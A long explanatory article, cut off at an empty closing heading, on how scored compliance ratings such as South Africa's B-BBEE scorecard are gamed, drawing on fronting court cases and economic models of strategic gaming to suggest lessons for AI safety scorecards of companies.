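# How scored compliance ratings are gamed, and what AI safety scorecards can learn from it

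## How a compliance score is made and what it is worth

A scored compliance rating turns points on a list of indicators into one grade or level, which others use to judge how far a firm meets a policy goal or standard. South African companies receive these ratings for black economic empowerment, listed companies worldwide receive them for environmental, social and governance (ESG) conduct, and AI developers have begun to receive them for safety. A good grade can bring contracts, capital or reputation, so firms have a reason to game the rating, which means raising the score without a matching improvement in what it is meant to measure.

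The South African system has published points, statutory force and criminal penalties, so its workings are the easiest to follow from start to finish.

### What the South African law is for

Broad-based black economic empowerment (B-BBEE) is South Africa's policy for increasing black people's participation in the economy. According to the preamble to Parliament of South Africa's *Broad-Based Black Economic Empowerment Act, 2003* (2003), apartheid used race to control access to productive resources and skills, and the economy still excluded most of the population from owning productive assets. The Act defines "black people" as African, Coloured (the official South African term for people of mixed ancestry) and Indian citizens. Its objectives include a substantial change in who owns and manages companies, more skilled jobs for black people, and better access to finance for small black-owned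 firms. The indicators, weights and targets are in codes of good practice, which the Act empowers the trade minister to issue; the Act itself contains no points.

By 2012 the government wanted to repair the system. *BEE is imperative for growth* (2012), a report by the state news agency SAnews, says then trade minister Rob Davies named two problems: fronting, in which black people own or control a firm on paper only, and the large sums that small businesses paid consultants to prove their compliance. Parliament's 2013 amendment created the B-BBEE Commission to oversee the Act and investigate complaints. It also made fronting and misrepresenting a firm's status crimes, with penalties of up to ten years in prison for a person and 10% of annual turnover for a company. State bodies may cancel a contract won with knowingly false information, and a convicted firm can lose the right to do business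 with the state for ten years.

The policy is contested, at home and abroad. Its defenders point to how much remains to change. The B-BBEE Commission's *Presentation to the Portfolio Committee on Trade and Industry* (2022) put black people at 92% of the population and black ownership of the economy at about 31%. The ownership figure rests partly on data from B-BBEE certificates, so any gaming of the certificates would inflate it. Critics include Bernstein (2026), who argued in *Treasury’s new draft procurement regulations will raise costs and deepen corruption* that the state's proposed rules for preferential buying have too many objectives, which makes performance harder to judge. Opponents have also gone to court. Ryan (2026), in *High court sets aside Tau's decision to gazette legal sector BEE code*, reported that four large law firms and the trade union Solidarity persuaded the High Court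 to set aside the minister's gazetting of a code for the legal profession. The court did not decide whether the code's provisions were lawful.

Whether the policy is just is a separate question from whether its scorecard measures well. The current minister, Parks Tau, defends the policy without reservation but wants the measurement to change. In SAnews' *B-BBEE must be about ownership that earns real control* (2026), he described a move "from compliance to outcomes", and from people holding a certificate to people owning productive assets.

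### Five elements, eight levels

A large company earns points under five elements. The ministry printed the current figures beside its proposed new ones in the Department of Trade, Industry and Competition's *Draft Statement 000* (2026):

| Element | What earns points | Points | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Black people's effective ownership of the firm | 25 | – |
| Management control | Black people's effective control of the firm | 19 | – |
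| Skills development | Training for black employees and other black people | 20 | 5 |
| Enterprise and supplier development | Buying from well-rated suppliers; helping black-owned firms grow | 40 | 4 |
| Socio-economic development | Projects that give black people access to the economy | 5 | – |
| Total | | 109 | 9 |

The 40 in that table is out of date. The Department of Trade and Industry's *Amended Code Series 400, Statement 400* (2019), which sets out the detailed rules for the element, lists 27 points for procurement, 10 for supplier development (helping firms in the company's own supply chain) and 5 for enterprise development (helping firms outside it), for a total of 42. The 2019 revision raised procurement from 25 to 27 but left the main table unchanged.

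The total then converts to a level, and each level carries a "recognition" percentage that matters to customers. The table comes from the codes, as set out by Van de Rheede (2022), in *Black economic empowerment in South Africa*:

| Level | Points | Recognition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 or more | 135% |
| 2 | 95 to under 100 | 125% |
| 3 | 90 to under 95 | 110% |
| 4 | 80 to under 90 | 100% |
| 5 | 75 to under 80 | 80% |
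| 6 | 70 to under 75 | 60% |
| 7 | 55 to under 70 | 50% |
| 8 | 40 to under 55 | 10% |
| Non-compliant | under 40 | 0% |

Ownership, skills development, and enterprise and supplier development are "priority elements" with minimum scores. A large firm must earn at least 40% of the ownership points for net value (roughly, the debt-free worth of black shareholders' stakes), of the skills points, and of the points in each of the three parts of enterprise and supplier development. If it misses any of these minimums, it drops one level. Empowerdex (2019), a verification agency, calculated the procurement minimum as 10.8 points, based on the new total of 27. Management control has no minimum, so a company with full marks and every bonus elsewhere could score zero for it and still reach 101 points, which is Level 1.

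Some industries have their own scorecards. The Commission counted ten approved sector codes in 2022, and a firm in one of those sectors may use only that sector's code.

The points may soon change. The January 2026 draft would add 20 points for paying into a new Transformation Fund, meant to channel money to black-owned businesses. Enterprise and supplier development would then list 62 points, of which a firm could earn at most 47. Steyn's *Unpacking the Significant Proposed Changes to the “Generic” Codes of Good Practice* (2026), written for clients of the law firm Werksmans, described the proposals as "not yet binding". SAnews' *B-BBEE must deliver meaningful economic benefits* (2026) reported that officials were still gathering public input on the future framework in late November.

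### Lighter rules for small firms

Most of this scoring process does not apply to the smallest businesses. The Department of Trade and Industry's *Amended Code Series 000, Statement 000* (2019) classifies a firm with annual revenue of R10 million or less as an exempted micro enterprise, one with revenue between R10 million and R50 million as a qualifying small enterprise, and one with revenue above that as large. The 2026 draft does not change these limits.

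An exempted micro enterprise is automatically rated Level 4, rising to Level 2 if black people own at least 51% of it and to Level 1 if they own all of it. A qualifying small enterprise with majority black ownership gets Level 2 or Level 1 on the same terms. To prove their status, these firms need only a sworn affidavit, renewed each year, that states their revenue and percentage of black ownership, though a micro enterprise may use a certificate from the companies registry instead. Other qualifying small enterprises fill in a shorter scorecard with somewhat different weights, such as 15 points for management control and 25 for skills.

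The affidavit addresses Davies's complaint about consultants. The Commission has enforced its use firmly, advising buyers that they must accept affidavits from firms that qualify and that a verification agency's certificate for such a firm is generally invalid, IT-Online reported. The affidavit saves small firms money, but it also leaves the rating open to gaming, because a small firm's Level 1 rests on two figures and an oath. Under the codes, splitting a business to stay under a revenue limit may be an offence.

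### One firm, worked through

Rooikrans Lighting is an invented manufacturer with revenue of R200 million and after-tax profit of R10 million. It is a large enterprise not covered by a sector code. It earns 23 points for ownership, 11 for management control, 19 for skills and all 5 for socio-economic development, and it clears the ownership and skills minimums. It spends R200,000 on supplier development, which meets the target of 2% of profit and earns 10 points. It spends another R100,000 on enterprise development, which meets the 1% target and earns 5. Its total before procurement is 73 points.

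Procurement takes more arithmetic. Rooikrans buys R100 million of goods and services that count. The formula multiplies each rand by the supplier's recognition percentage, and by a further 1.2 if the supplier is majority black-owned. So:

- R60 million goes to large Level 4 suppliers without a black majority, and counts as R60 million;
- R5 million goes to a wholly black-owned qualifying small enterprise at Level 1, and counts as R8.1 million (5 × 1.35 × 1.2);
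- R35 million goes to non-compliant suppliers, and counts as nothing.

The codes set five targets for these sums, and Rooikrans earns points in proportion to how much of each target it meets. The last column shows the result if Rooikrans moves R5 million of its spending from non-compliant suppliers to a wholly black-owned micro enterprise. Neither of Rooikrans's black-owned suppliers has enough women owners to count towards the bottom row.

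| Procurement from | Target (share of spending) | Maximum points | Points now | Points after the switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All recognised suppliers | 80% | 5 | 4.26 | 4.76 |
| Qualifying small enterprises | 15% | 3 | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| Exempted micro enterprises | 15% | 4 | 0 | 2.16 |
| Suppliers at least 51% black-owned | 50% | 11 | 1.78 | 3.56 |
| Suppliers at least 30% owned by black women | 12% | 4 | 0 | 0 |
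| Total | | 27 | 7.7 | 12.1 |

Before the switch, Rooikrans has 80.7 points, enough for Level 4. But only 7.7 of those points are for procurement, below the minimum of 10.8, so the firm drops to Level 5. After the switch it has 85.1 points, passes the procurement minimum and keeps Level 4. Moving one-twentieth of its purchases raises its recognition from 80% to 100%, and the only new paperwork about the supplier's status is the supplier's own affidavit.

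### Why the level is worth money

Much of the demand for good levels comes from the state. Section 10 of the Act requires every state body to apply the codes when it sets criteria for licences, designs its procurement policy, sells state-owned companies, enters partnerships with private firms or awards incentives and grants, though the minister may grant exemptions. How much a level will count in future tenders is unsettled, because new procurement regulations were still in draft in July 2026 (Bulbulia, 2026, *Stakeholders proffer suggestions for public procurement reforms*).

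Private buyers pass the demand on to their suppliers. A customer that spends R10 million with Rooikrans may count R8 million towards its own procurement score while Rooikrans is at Level 5, and the full R10 million at Level 4. Suppliers therefore advertise their levels. The law firm Cliffe Dekker Hofmeyr used its newsletter *Amendments to the B-BBEE Codes* (2019) to remind clients that its Level 1 status let them count 135% of what they paid it. A company that never deals with the state, directly or through its customers, has no legal duty to comply. Van de Rheede notes that such companies still feel pressure to do so, because private customers ask for a rating and some financial institutions are reluctant to lend without one.

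The rewards rise in uneven steps. When a firm goes from 54 points to 55, its recognition jumps from 10% to 50%, and the next 14 points bring it nothing more from customers. A manager looking at that table will put effort into the last point before a threshold, wherever that point is easiest to earn. In the Commission's 2020 figures, which Van de Rheede reproduces, about 60% of certificates were well up the scale, at Level 4 or better, and about 21% were non-compliant.

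### Who does what

The South African system has four roles, and other rating systems have most of them. The *rated firm* supplies the evidence and wants the grade. The *verifier* checks the evidence and issues the result. For large South African companies, this is a private verification agency that the rated firm usually chooses and pays. The *accreditor*, here the South African National Accreditation System (SANAS), approves the verifier. The Commission tells buyers to reject certificates from agencies that SANAS has not accredited. The *user* relies on the score to award a contract, grant a licence or make a loan.

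These roles can overlap. A small firm with an affidavit in effect verifies itself. A private customer uses its supplier's level and is also a rated firm. The supplier's Level 1 raises the customer's score whether or not the supplier deserves it, so the customer has little reason to check the certificate closely.

An ESG rating is a private agency's score of a company's environmental, social and governance conduct, or of the financial risk that these matters pose to the company. MSCI, one of the largest agencies, grades companies from AAA down to CCC. Investors pay for much of the work through subscriptions, though some agencies charge the companies they rate or sell them other services. Fund managers use the ratings to choose shares, index providers use them to build ESG indices, and some lenders tie a loan's interest rate to them. Each agency picks its own indicators and weights rather than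 using a government scorecard, and for most of the industry's history nobody accredited the agencies.

An AI safety scorecard is a published comparison that grades AI companies, or their models, on safety practices or test results. For example, the AI Safety Index, published by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, gives each company a letter grade. Donors and grantmakers typically pay for such scorecards, and anyone can read them free. The likely users are journalists, policymakers, investors, business customers and people deciding where to work, so a good grade mostly benefits a company's reputation. The graders rely heavily on what companies publish or report about themselves. In that respect, an AI company is more like the South African micro enterprise that submits an affidavit than the large firm whose records are checked by a verification agency.

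### Goodhart's law

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers use it as a means of control. The popular version, known as Goodhart's law, is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. An indicator may track the underlying quality fairly well until contracts depend on it. Firms then look for the cheapest way to improve the indicator, which may not improve the quality. Goodhart's law describes only a tendency, so it can't be used to estimate how many firms will behave like this or how far a particular score will diverge from actual quality.

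If the new micro enterprise makes the components for Rooikrans's R5 million order itself, hires people and earns a profit, the extra points reflect what the Act set out to achieve. But Rooikrans's scorecard would show the same 85.1 points if the enterprise had no workshop and passed the order to the old non-compliant supplier for a small fee, unless somebody checked.

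## The difference between gaming a score and improving what it measures

Rooikrans's extra points reflect improvement if its new supplier is a working factory. If the supplier is a shell company, the points reflect gaming, because black people's real participation in the economy has not risen to match.

Computer scientists make the same distinction in terms of cause and effect. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025), a simulation study of how people react to a published scoring rule, separates causal features, which affect whether a person truly qualifies, from non-causal ones, which can affect only the score. Changing a causal feature is improvement, and changing a non-causal one is gaming. For a supplier, the workshop is a causal feature and the affidavit is a non-causal one.

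Scores also go up for reasons that are neither improvement nor gaming. Each of these events would raise Rooikrans's score for skills development:

| What happens | Does real training improve? | What to call it |
|---|---|---|
| Rooikrans trains apprentices, who qualify as electricians | Yes | Improvement |
| It pays for a course that teaches staff nothing, and claims the cost | No | Gaming |
| It invents invoices for a course that never ran | No | Gaming by forgery |
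| A clerk enters one invoice twice by accident | No | Honest error |
| It persuades the minister to give training more points | No | Lobbying |

Forgery fits the definition of gaming, but it should be treated separately because most gaming needs no false document. A verifier who looks only for fakes will pass a shell company whose papers are all genuine. Honest errors are not gaming, because they are not attempts to raise the score and can also lower it. But if Rooikrans notices the double entry and keeps quiet, it is gaming from then on. Lobbying changes the rule itself. It may be self-serving or it may fix a bad indicator, and it should be judged by whether the new rule measures the goal better.

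### Hard cases

Suppose Rooikrans cares nothing for its workers' careers and trains them only for the points, but trains them well. This is still improvement, because the workers gain the skills whatever the firm's motive. The main reason to attach rewards to a score is to get effort out of indifferent firms. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) warns against treating every effort to raise a score as gaming. It quotes the education researcher Daniel Koretz, who listed seven ways of preparing pupils for a high-stakes test: working more effectively, teaching more, working harder, reallocation, alignment, coaching and cheating. Supporters of testing hope for more and better teaching, and nobody defends cheating. Reallocation, alignment and coaching are harder to classify.

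An AI company that publishes a safety policy its staff have followed for years has not gamed a scorecard, although its grade rises without any change in conduct, which counts as gaming on a literal reading of the definition. The old grade was too low because the graders could not see the policy, and the new one is more accurate. "Matching" therefore has to refer to the level of the score as well as the change in it. Gaming pushes a score above what a fully informed assessor would give. Publishing a true policy moves the grade towards that level, while publishing only the flattering half of it could move the grade past. This matters when comparing scorecards over several years, because average grades can rise as companies disclose more, without any company becoming safer.

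The most difficult case is a firm that drops good work because it earns no points. Rooikrans closes a free clinic for its workers and spends the money on training, which does earn points. The training is real and the records are accurate. If the score is meant to measure only skills, the firm has improved. But some users may take its level as a sign of how well it serves black workers in general. If the clinic was worth more to those workers than the training, the score has risen while the quality those users care about has fallen, which meets the definition of gaming even though nobody hid anything. Anyone who accuses a firm of gaming a score is also making a claim about what the score is for, so people who disagree about the purpose of empowerment policy will also disagree about which firms are gaming it.

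### Work that earns no points

Economists have a model of the clinic problem. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies workers who have several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. It starts from a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Opponents argued that a fixed salary would be better, because they feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing to drill the basic skills in the test.

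Holmstrom and Milgrom showed when opponents of incentive pay are right. In their example, a builder renovating a home divides his attention between speed, which the owner can measure, and care, which the owner can't. A job done with no care at all is worthless. For a flat fee, the builder will do a certain amount of work and doesn't mind how he divides it between the two. If the owner adds a bonus for speed, an hour spent on speed pays more than an hour spent on care, so the builder puts all his attention into speed and ruins the job. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even if the builder doesn't mind financial risk.

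The harder a task is to measure, the weaker the reward should be for any task that competes with it. But if doing the measured task makes the unmeasured one easier, rewarding the first helps both. For example, a firm that keeps good training records for its scorecard may also find it easier to promote the right people.

For a rating, the nearest equivalent of the flat fee is to attach less money to the grade. But the flat fee works because the builder will do some careful work without a bonus, and governments usually set up scorecards because they think firms will not act unprompted.

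### Why higher stakes can make a score less informative

Higher rewards can also make a score less informative. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models people or firms that differ in their natural action, which is what they would do if nobody rewarded the score, and in their gaming ability, which is how easily they can raise the score. As the stakes rise, the score becomes more informative about gaming ability and less informative about the natural action.

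A simplified version makes the effect easy to calculate:

score = quality + *k* × gaming ability

Here *k* stands for the stakes. Suppose that across all firms the variance, a measure of spread, is 100 for quality and 25 for gaming ability. Firms then typically differ from the average by about 10 points in quality and 5 in gaming ability. Suppose also that the two are independent, so knowing a firm's quality doesn't help predict its gaming ability. The variance of the score is then 100 + 25*k*², and the share of it that reflects quality is 100 ÷ (100 + 25*k*²). That share is 100% when *k* is 0, 80% when *k* is 1 and 50% when *k* is 2.

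Firms can change places in the ranking as the stakes rise. Suppose one firm has a quality of 60 and a gaming ability of 2, and another has 55 and 8. With no stakes, the higher-quality firm leads 60 to 55. It trails 62 to 63 at *k* = 1, and 64 to 71 at *k* = 2.

The calculation assumes that every firm faces the same stakes, that there is no measurement error, and that firms respond to higher stakes only by gaming, not by changing their quality. It also counts only differences between firms. If every firm could add exactly five points, the ranking would not change, and a user who knew this could subtract five. But B-BBEE has fixed thresholds, so five extra points for every firm would lift many of them by a level.

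Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, give plausible examples in both directions. Students from better-off homes tend to have both better schooling and better coaching for tests. Online sellers who pay for fake reviews may also be the ones who cut corners on their products. Their formulas, applied to the same variances, give these shares of the score's variation that quality accounts for:

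| Stakes (*k*) | Independent | Good firms game better (correlation 0.5) | Good firms game worse (correlation −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 80% | 89% | 75% |
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 25% |

When good firms are also good at gaming, the score loses less information as the stakes rise, but it still loses some. The result reverses only if users value gaming ability itself. If they care about the sum of quality and gaming ability, and the two are again independent, the score accounts for 80% of the variation in that sum at *k* = 0, 100% at *k* = 1 and 90% at *k* = 2.

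Brazil's government used a national exam, the ENEM, to measure the quality of high schools, so pupils had little at stake. From 2009, federal universities began to select students by their ENEM scores, starting at different times in different states. *Stakes and Signals* (Reyes, Riehl and Xu, 2024) uses this difference in timing to compare similar pupils who sat the exam with low and high stakes. Higher stakes widened the gap between private-school and public-school pupils' scores by about 10%. They also strengthened the correlation between pupils' scores and their later persistence and graduation at college, by roughly 10–30%. Private-school pupils had improved in a wide range of skills that were useful at college, not just in exam technique.

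Whether company ratings work the same way depends on how preparing for them changes a firm. Cramming for a mathematics exam teaches a pupil some mathematics, but a firm that pays a consultant to write its policies may learn nothing. Still, a firm organised enough to put its documents in order may also be better run in other ways.

New users of a score raise the stakes for those being scored. Frankel and Kartik found that showing the same behaviour to more observers can make it less informative to those who were already watching. If a bank starts asking borrowers for their B-BBEE level, the borrowers' customers who already relied on that level may find it less reliable.

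### When points reward real effort

Frankel and Kartik treat quality as given. Kleinberg and Raghavan assume people can choose between improving and gaming, and ask whether a scoring rule can make improvement the better choice.

Their example is a student with limited time to spend on a test and homework. Suppose an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test, an hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework, and an hour of studying adds 2 points to each. If only the test counts, cheating beats studying by 3 points to 2. If both count equally, an hour of studying earns 4 points and an hour of cheating or copying earns 3, so the student studies. With these numbers, studying is at least as good as cheating or copying as long as the test carries between a third and two-thirds of the grade.

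Balanced weights cannot always make studying worthwhile. If an hour of studying added only 1 point to each piece of work, the student could get the same marks from 20 minutes of cheating and 20 minutes of copying, and no choice of weights would change that. Whether any weights can work depends on what an hour of studying adds to each mark, divided by what an hour of the matching shortcut adds. If these fractions sum to more than 1, some set of weights works, and if they sum to less than 1, none does. Here they are one-third and one-third, but if studying added 2 points, they would be two-thirds and two-thirds, and some weights would work. Kleinberg and Raghavan also proved that if any scoring rule can bring out the desired effort, a weighted sum can, provided that better results never lower the score. Adding up points is therefore not the weakness of a scorecard. If all the indicators are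 too easy to fake, changing the weights will not help, and the designer needs new indicators or better checks.

The best indicators all improve as a result of the same real work. Good food brings a restaurant both praise and customers, though a restaurant can also buy fake reviews or pay people to check in at the door. Likewise, a supplier that really makes components has wage records, tax records and electricity bills, and a shell company would have to fake each of them separately.

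These results assume that the designer knows how effort turns into points and that the people being scored know the rule and respond to it perfectly. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) drops the assumption that the people being scored fully understand the rule. They also aim only to pass with a reasonably high probability, whereas the people in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model always want a higher score. Aiming to pass is closer to the situation of a firm with 79 points, which needs one more point to reach Level 4 and gains nothing from its customers for the nine points after that.

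### Less weight on what is cheap to fake

The natural response to an indicator that is easy to fake is to give it less weight. Frankel and Kartik calculated how much less in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*. A bank, for example, might set the size of a loan by multiplying a score by some weight. If nobody gamed the score, the right weight would be 1. In their numerical example, quality and gaming ability vary equally and independently. A bank that keeps adjusting its weight as borrowers respond will settle at about 0.68, but the most accurate weight is about 0.59.

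A weight of 0.68 makes the best use of the data the bank has, so a slightly lower weight works almost as well on that data. But the lower weight also gives borrowers less reason to game, which makes the data better. The bank has to commit to the lower weight, though. Once borrowers are gaming less, the new data will seem to justify a weight of about 0.74, and if the bank raises the weight to match, borrowers will game more again.

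By Frankel and Kartik's formula, after correcting for average inflation, giving the score a weight of 1 produces a squared error of 1.00, which is no better than ignoring the score. The error falls to 0.32 with a weight of 0.68 and to 0.29 with a weight of 0.59. In this example, most of the gain comes from allowing for gaming at all, and lowering the weight from 0.68 to 0.59 adds little.

Ball (2025), in *Scoring Strategic Agents*, extended the analysis to scores with several indicators. The most accurate score gives some indicators too little weight, to deter firms from distorting them, and gives others too much, so that the total is right on average. Ball also found that users can be better off seeing only the total than seeing every indicator, because they then can't put full weight on the indicators that are easy to fake.

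Frankel and Kartik's model treats all effort as gaming, so it leaves out a drawback of low weights. If a scorecard offers fewer points for training, firms have less reason to fake training but also less reason to provide it. Partial fixes can also backfire. Gans and Kominers found in *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank* that making a score somewhat harder to game can increase gaming when the score sets a price, such as an interest rate. If the score mostly reflected gaming to begin with, lenders' trust in it grows faster than gaming gets harder, so a high score becomes more valuable. Gaming does not increase in this way when the score ranks candidates for a fixed number of places.

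A designer can also raise the pass mark to allow for cheating. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, studied tests that a firm can cheat by faking what goes into them, as carmakers did with software that cut emissions only during testing. Suppose a regulator wants to approve firms that deserve at least 80 points, and faking each point costs a firm a tenth of what approval is worth. The regulator can set the pass mark at 90. A firm that deserves 79 would have to fake 11 points, which costs more than approval is worth, so it does not try. A firm that deserves 85 fakes five points and passes. The firms that pass are exactly those that deserve at least 80.

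The result is neat, but it relies on deserving firms to cheat. A firm that knowingly misrepresented its status this way would commit a crime under the B-BBEE Act, and an honest firm with 85 points would fail the test. Perez-Richet and Skreta's findings on detection are easier to use. When faking is cheap, even the best test has to approve some undeserving firms, and this is also when detection helps most. When faking costs nothing, a test without detection gives no useful information.

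### Secret weights

Firms that don't know a score's weights cannot target the points that are easiest to earn. Google has defended its search rankings this way. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* reports that when some retailers manipulated its results, Google disclosed less about its algorithm, although many retailers wanted it to disclose more.

Kleinberg and Raghavan note that secrecy is not generally seen as a robust solution. People can learn a good deal about a rule by watching the decisions it produces, and until they do, insiders have an advantage. In company ratings, the insiders would include consultants who have seen many clients' results, so secrecy could increase demand for the people who help firms game the score.

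*Strategic games and algorithmic transparency* (2019) challenges the common assumption that the risk of gaming makes secrecy good for society, and examines when that risk outweighs the benefits of openness. Much depends on the indicators. If the easiest way to earn points is to do the real work, publishing the weights shows firms where to put their effort. The case for secrecy is stronger when the indicators are easy to fake and the designer has no better ones. Even then, a firm with a poor grade cannot tell what to fix or whether the grader made a mistake, and the public cannot judge whether the weights are sensible. These problems are serious when the grade affects who wins state contracts.

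A rating body can publish all its weights and still keep its inspections unpredictable by not announcing which invoices it will ask for or which suppliers it will visit. Firms can gradually work out a fixed formula, but they can't predict what an inspector will choose at random each year. Random checks pose little risk to a firm whose training is real.

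## Fronting: black ownership on paper without control or benefit

In one form of fronting, a company's black shareholders are real people who hold genuine shares but have no say in the business. A random check of invoices would not catch this. Judges have examined several alleged fronting schemes in detail.

### What the Act counts as fronting

South Africa's Parliament added the definition of fronting in a 2013 amendment, which took effect in October 2014. The definition begins with a general clause covering any arrangement or conduct that "directly or indirectly undermines or frustrates" the Act's objectives. Read literally, that could include box-ticking, in which a firm earns points for something real and permitted that does little for the goal. The definition then lists four specific practices.

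A company is fronting if it appoints black people and then discourages or prevents them from taking a substantial part in its core activities. For example, it might appoint a black operations director but never invite them to operations meetings.

The Act also counts it as fronting when a firm profits from its B-BBEE status but black people don't receive the share that the legal documents give them. Suppose Rooikrans wins a contract because of its B-BBEE level, and its shareholders' agreement promises black investors 30% of the dividends. If Rooikrans pays them only 5%, it is fronting, even if they attend every board meeting.

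A firm also may not enter a legal relationship with a black person to raise its level and then withhold the rewards that would normally come with that person's position. The B-BBEE Commission told Parliament of a fishing case that seems to fit. It found that two white men had used black employees as fronts to obtain fishing rights, one of which runs until 2032.

In the remaining practice, companies make agreements with each other to gain or improve a B-BBEE level. The Act lists three warning signs: significant limits on the choice of suppliers or customers, too few resources to keep the business going, and terms that independent parties would not have agreed to. A supplier to Rooikrans that has no workshop and passes each order to another firm for a small fee would show at least one of these signs. The Act does not join the three with "and" or "or", so it is unclear whether one is enough.

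Some false claims about black ownership involve no front. The Commission found that a courier firm had described itself as wholly black-owned because its white owner said, without offering evidence, that his mother had told him his real father was Coloured. This is misrepresentation, which is a separate offence from fronting.

### Knowledge and punishment

Before the amendment, prosecutors had to treat fronting as ordinary fraud, which requires proof of intention, a misrepresentation, and actual or potential harm. *Interpretation of "Fronting Practice"* (Gerber and Van Eck, 2019) reports that the then minister, Rob Davies, blamed this reliance on fraud law for the state's poor conviction rate.

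The newer offence is easier to prove. A person must commit it "knowingly", but the Act defines that word to include people who reasonably ought to have known, or who would have known had they made the enquiries they ought to have made. The head of procurement at Rooikrans could not escape liability by deliberately never visiting a suspiciously cheap source of points.

For Rooikrans, the maximum fine of 10% of turnover would be R20 million, or two years' profit, though the court must take the value of the transaction into account. The ten-year ban on state business could cost a government contractor more than the fine, but the court may limit the ban to the directors, members or shareholders responsible. Verification professionals and state officials must report any fronting they become aware of, and can go to prison for up to a year if they don't.

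### The pump contracts in Cape Town

The leading case on the state's duty to act predates the statutory offence. Viking Pony Africa Pumps, which supplied equipment for water and sewage works, claimed to be 70% owned by "historically disadvantaged individuals", the category that earned preference points at the time. Its competitor Hidro-Tech, whose figure was 30%, kept losing City of Cape Town contracts to Viking despite offering lower prices.

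Hidro-Tech then hired two former directors of Viking and its sister company. The Supreme Court of Appeal of South Africa's *Viking Pony Africa Pumps v Hidro-Tech Systems* (2010) sets out what they confirmed on oath. Johannes James had been a director of Viking for three years and owned 35% of it. He said he took no part in meaningful decisions and never saw the accounts. He earned R5,600 a month, while a white employee who was not on Viking's board earned R23,500. The complaint alleged that most of the profit from the City's contracts went to the sister company, which was wholly white-owned and worked from the same premises.

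James received R47,000 in dividends over the three years. That alone proves little, because a company may keep its profits to invest. But retained profits should make the shares more valuable, and James got only R23,000 for his 35% when he left. At that price the whole company would have been worth about R66,000, or less than three weeks of the R1.5 million annual profit alleged in the complaint.

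The City sent the complaint to the firm that managed its supplier database, which did not look beyond a company's stated shareholding. One official recorded legal advice not to "involve the City". The High Court ordered the City to act, and Viking lost two appeals. The Constitutional Court held unanimously in *Viking Pony Africa Pumps (Pty) Ltd t/a Tricom Africa v Hidro-Tech Systems* (2010) that state bodies must investigate plausible allegations of fronting. The law blog Constitutionally Speaking quotes the passage in which the court said that a reasonable suspicion is enough to trigger this duty.

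The only issue in the appeals was whether the City could take no action on a serious complaint, so they did not establish that Viking was a front. The High Court judge had concluded that James and the other black shareholder lacked control to match their shares, but lawyers for both sides later agreed that he should not have weighed that evidence.

### The locomotives that were too tall

In 2011 the state-owned Passenger Rail Agency of South Africa (PRASA) invited bids for about 60 diesel-electric locomotives. The contract went to Swifambo, a newly formed black-owned company with no factory and no expertise in building trains. Swifambo arranged to buy the locomotives from Vossloh, a manufacturer in Spain, and sell them to PRASA. GroundUp's *Appeal Court strikes down infamous locomotive contract* put the contract's value at about R3.5 billion, though other press reports gave R2.6 billion.

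Gerber and Van Eck report that Vossloh did all of the substantive work and controlled every aspect of the contract, including who sat on Swifambo's steering committee. Swifambo handled only minor administration. It did not know who Vossloh's suppliers were, and it had to destroy Vossloh's confidential information once the contract was complete.

After PRASA got a new board, whistle-blowers went to its members, who took their own agency's contract to court. The locomotives had also drawn attention because the first ones delivered were too tall for some of the country's lines. Van Wyk (2017), in *Prasa*, reported that the High Court set the contract aside and called Swifambo a "token participant" that had exchanged the use of its B-BBEE rating for money.

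Swifambo maintained that it was an innocent bidder. Cox Yeats' *The unlucky purchase* lists its grounds of appeal, which included a denial of fronting. The Supreme Court of Appeal ruled against it in 2018. Engineering News' *Swifambo appeal has 'no reasonable prospects of success'* reports that the Constitutional Court refused to hear a further appeal in 2019 and that the company was by then in liquidation.

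Corrupt officials were largely responsible for the award in this case. The 2018 judgment, which Polity published, opens by identifying dishonesty at PRASA as the award's main defect. According to Van Wyk, the High Court found that the specifications were tailored to suit Swifambo, and that Swifambo would have missed the 70% technical threshold if the evaluation committee had not manipulated the scores. The case is good evidence of what a front looks like, but this corruption makes it weaker evidence of what a firm can win with B-BBEE points alone.

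The Swifambo case also widened the legal meaning of fronting. Swifambo argued that its deal had exploited no black person. The High Court answered that no individual victim is necessary, because such deals exploit black people as a group, for whom the Act was written. Fronting also does not require deception, so a scheme still counts even if the buyer's officials know all about it.

Gerber and Van Eck welcome both points but think the judge misread one of the warning signs. He treated the confidentiality clause as a limit on the "identity" of suppliers. They believe the drafters meant to catch contracts that stop a black-owned firm from choosing its own suppliers and customers, and that ordinary clauses protecting trade secrets do not undermine the Act. They call the definition vague and ambiguous, which is a serious fault in a criminal law. The judge said the arrangement was a criminal offence,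 but this was a civil case, so nobody was convicted. PRASA had also awarded the contract in 2013, before the offence took effect.

### A joint venture in court

CRRC E-Loco Supply was a joint venture to build locomotives for Transnet, the state freight company. A Chinese manufacturer held 70% and a black-owned consortium, Matsete Basadi, held 30%. Two directors from the consortium complained to the Commission. According to *High Court Dismisses Application To Set Aside B-BBEE Commission's Findings* (2021), an account by the law firm ENS, they alleged that the manufacturer had kept consortium members out of key decisions, denied them information about the project and bullied them into approving financial records. They also said they had received no economic benefit.

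The B-BBEE Commission found fronting in 2018, and CRRC asked the High Court to set the findings aside. The court refused in July 2021. It found that the consortium had gained no skills in making or assembling locomotives and saw no evidence of income from the contracts. The court described the shareholders' agreement as "a ruse designed to disguise a window dressing type of a relationship" (quoted in B-BBEE Commission, 2021).

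The Commission's statement presented the ruling as a complete victory. It did not mention that, as ENS reported, the Commission could not yet publish its findings because other regulators had not finished their own investigations. The judge also held that the findings had no legal consequences by themselves. The Commission has to go to court to stop a fronting arrangement, and it has to persuade prosecutors if it wants one punished.

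### Findings lost to a deadline

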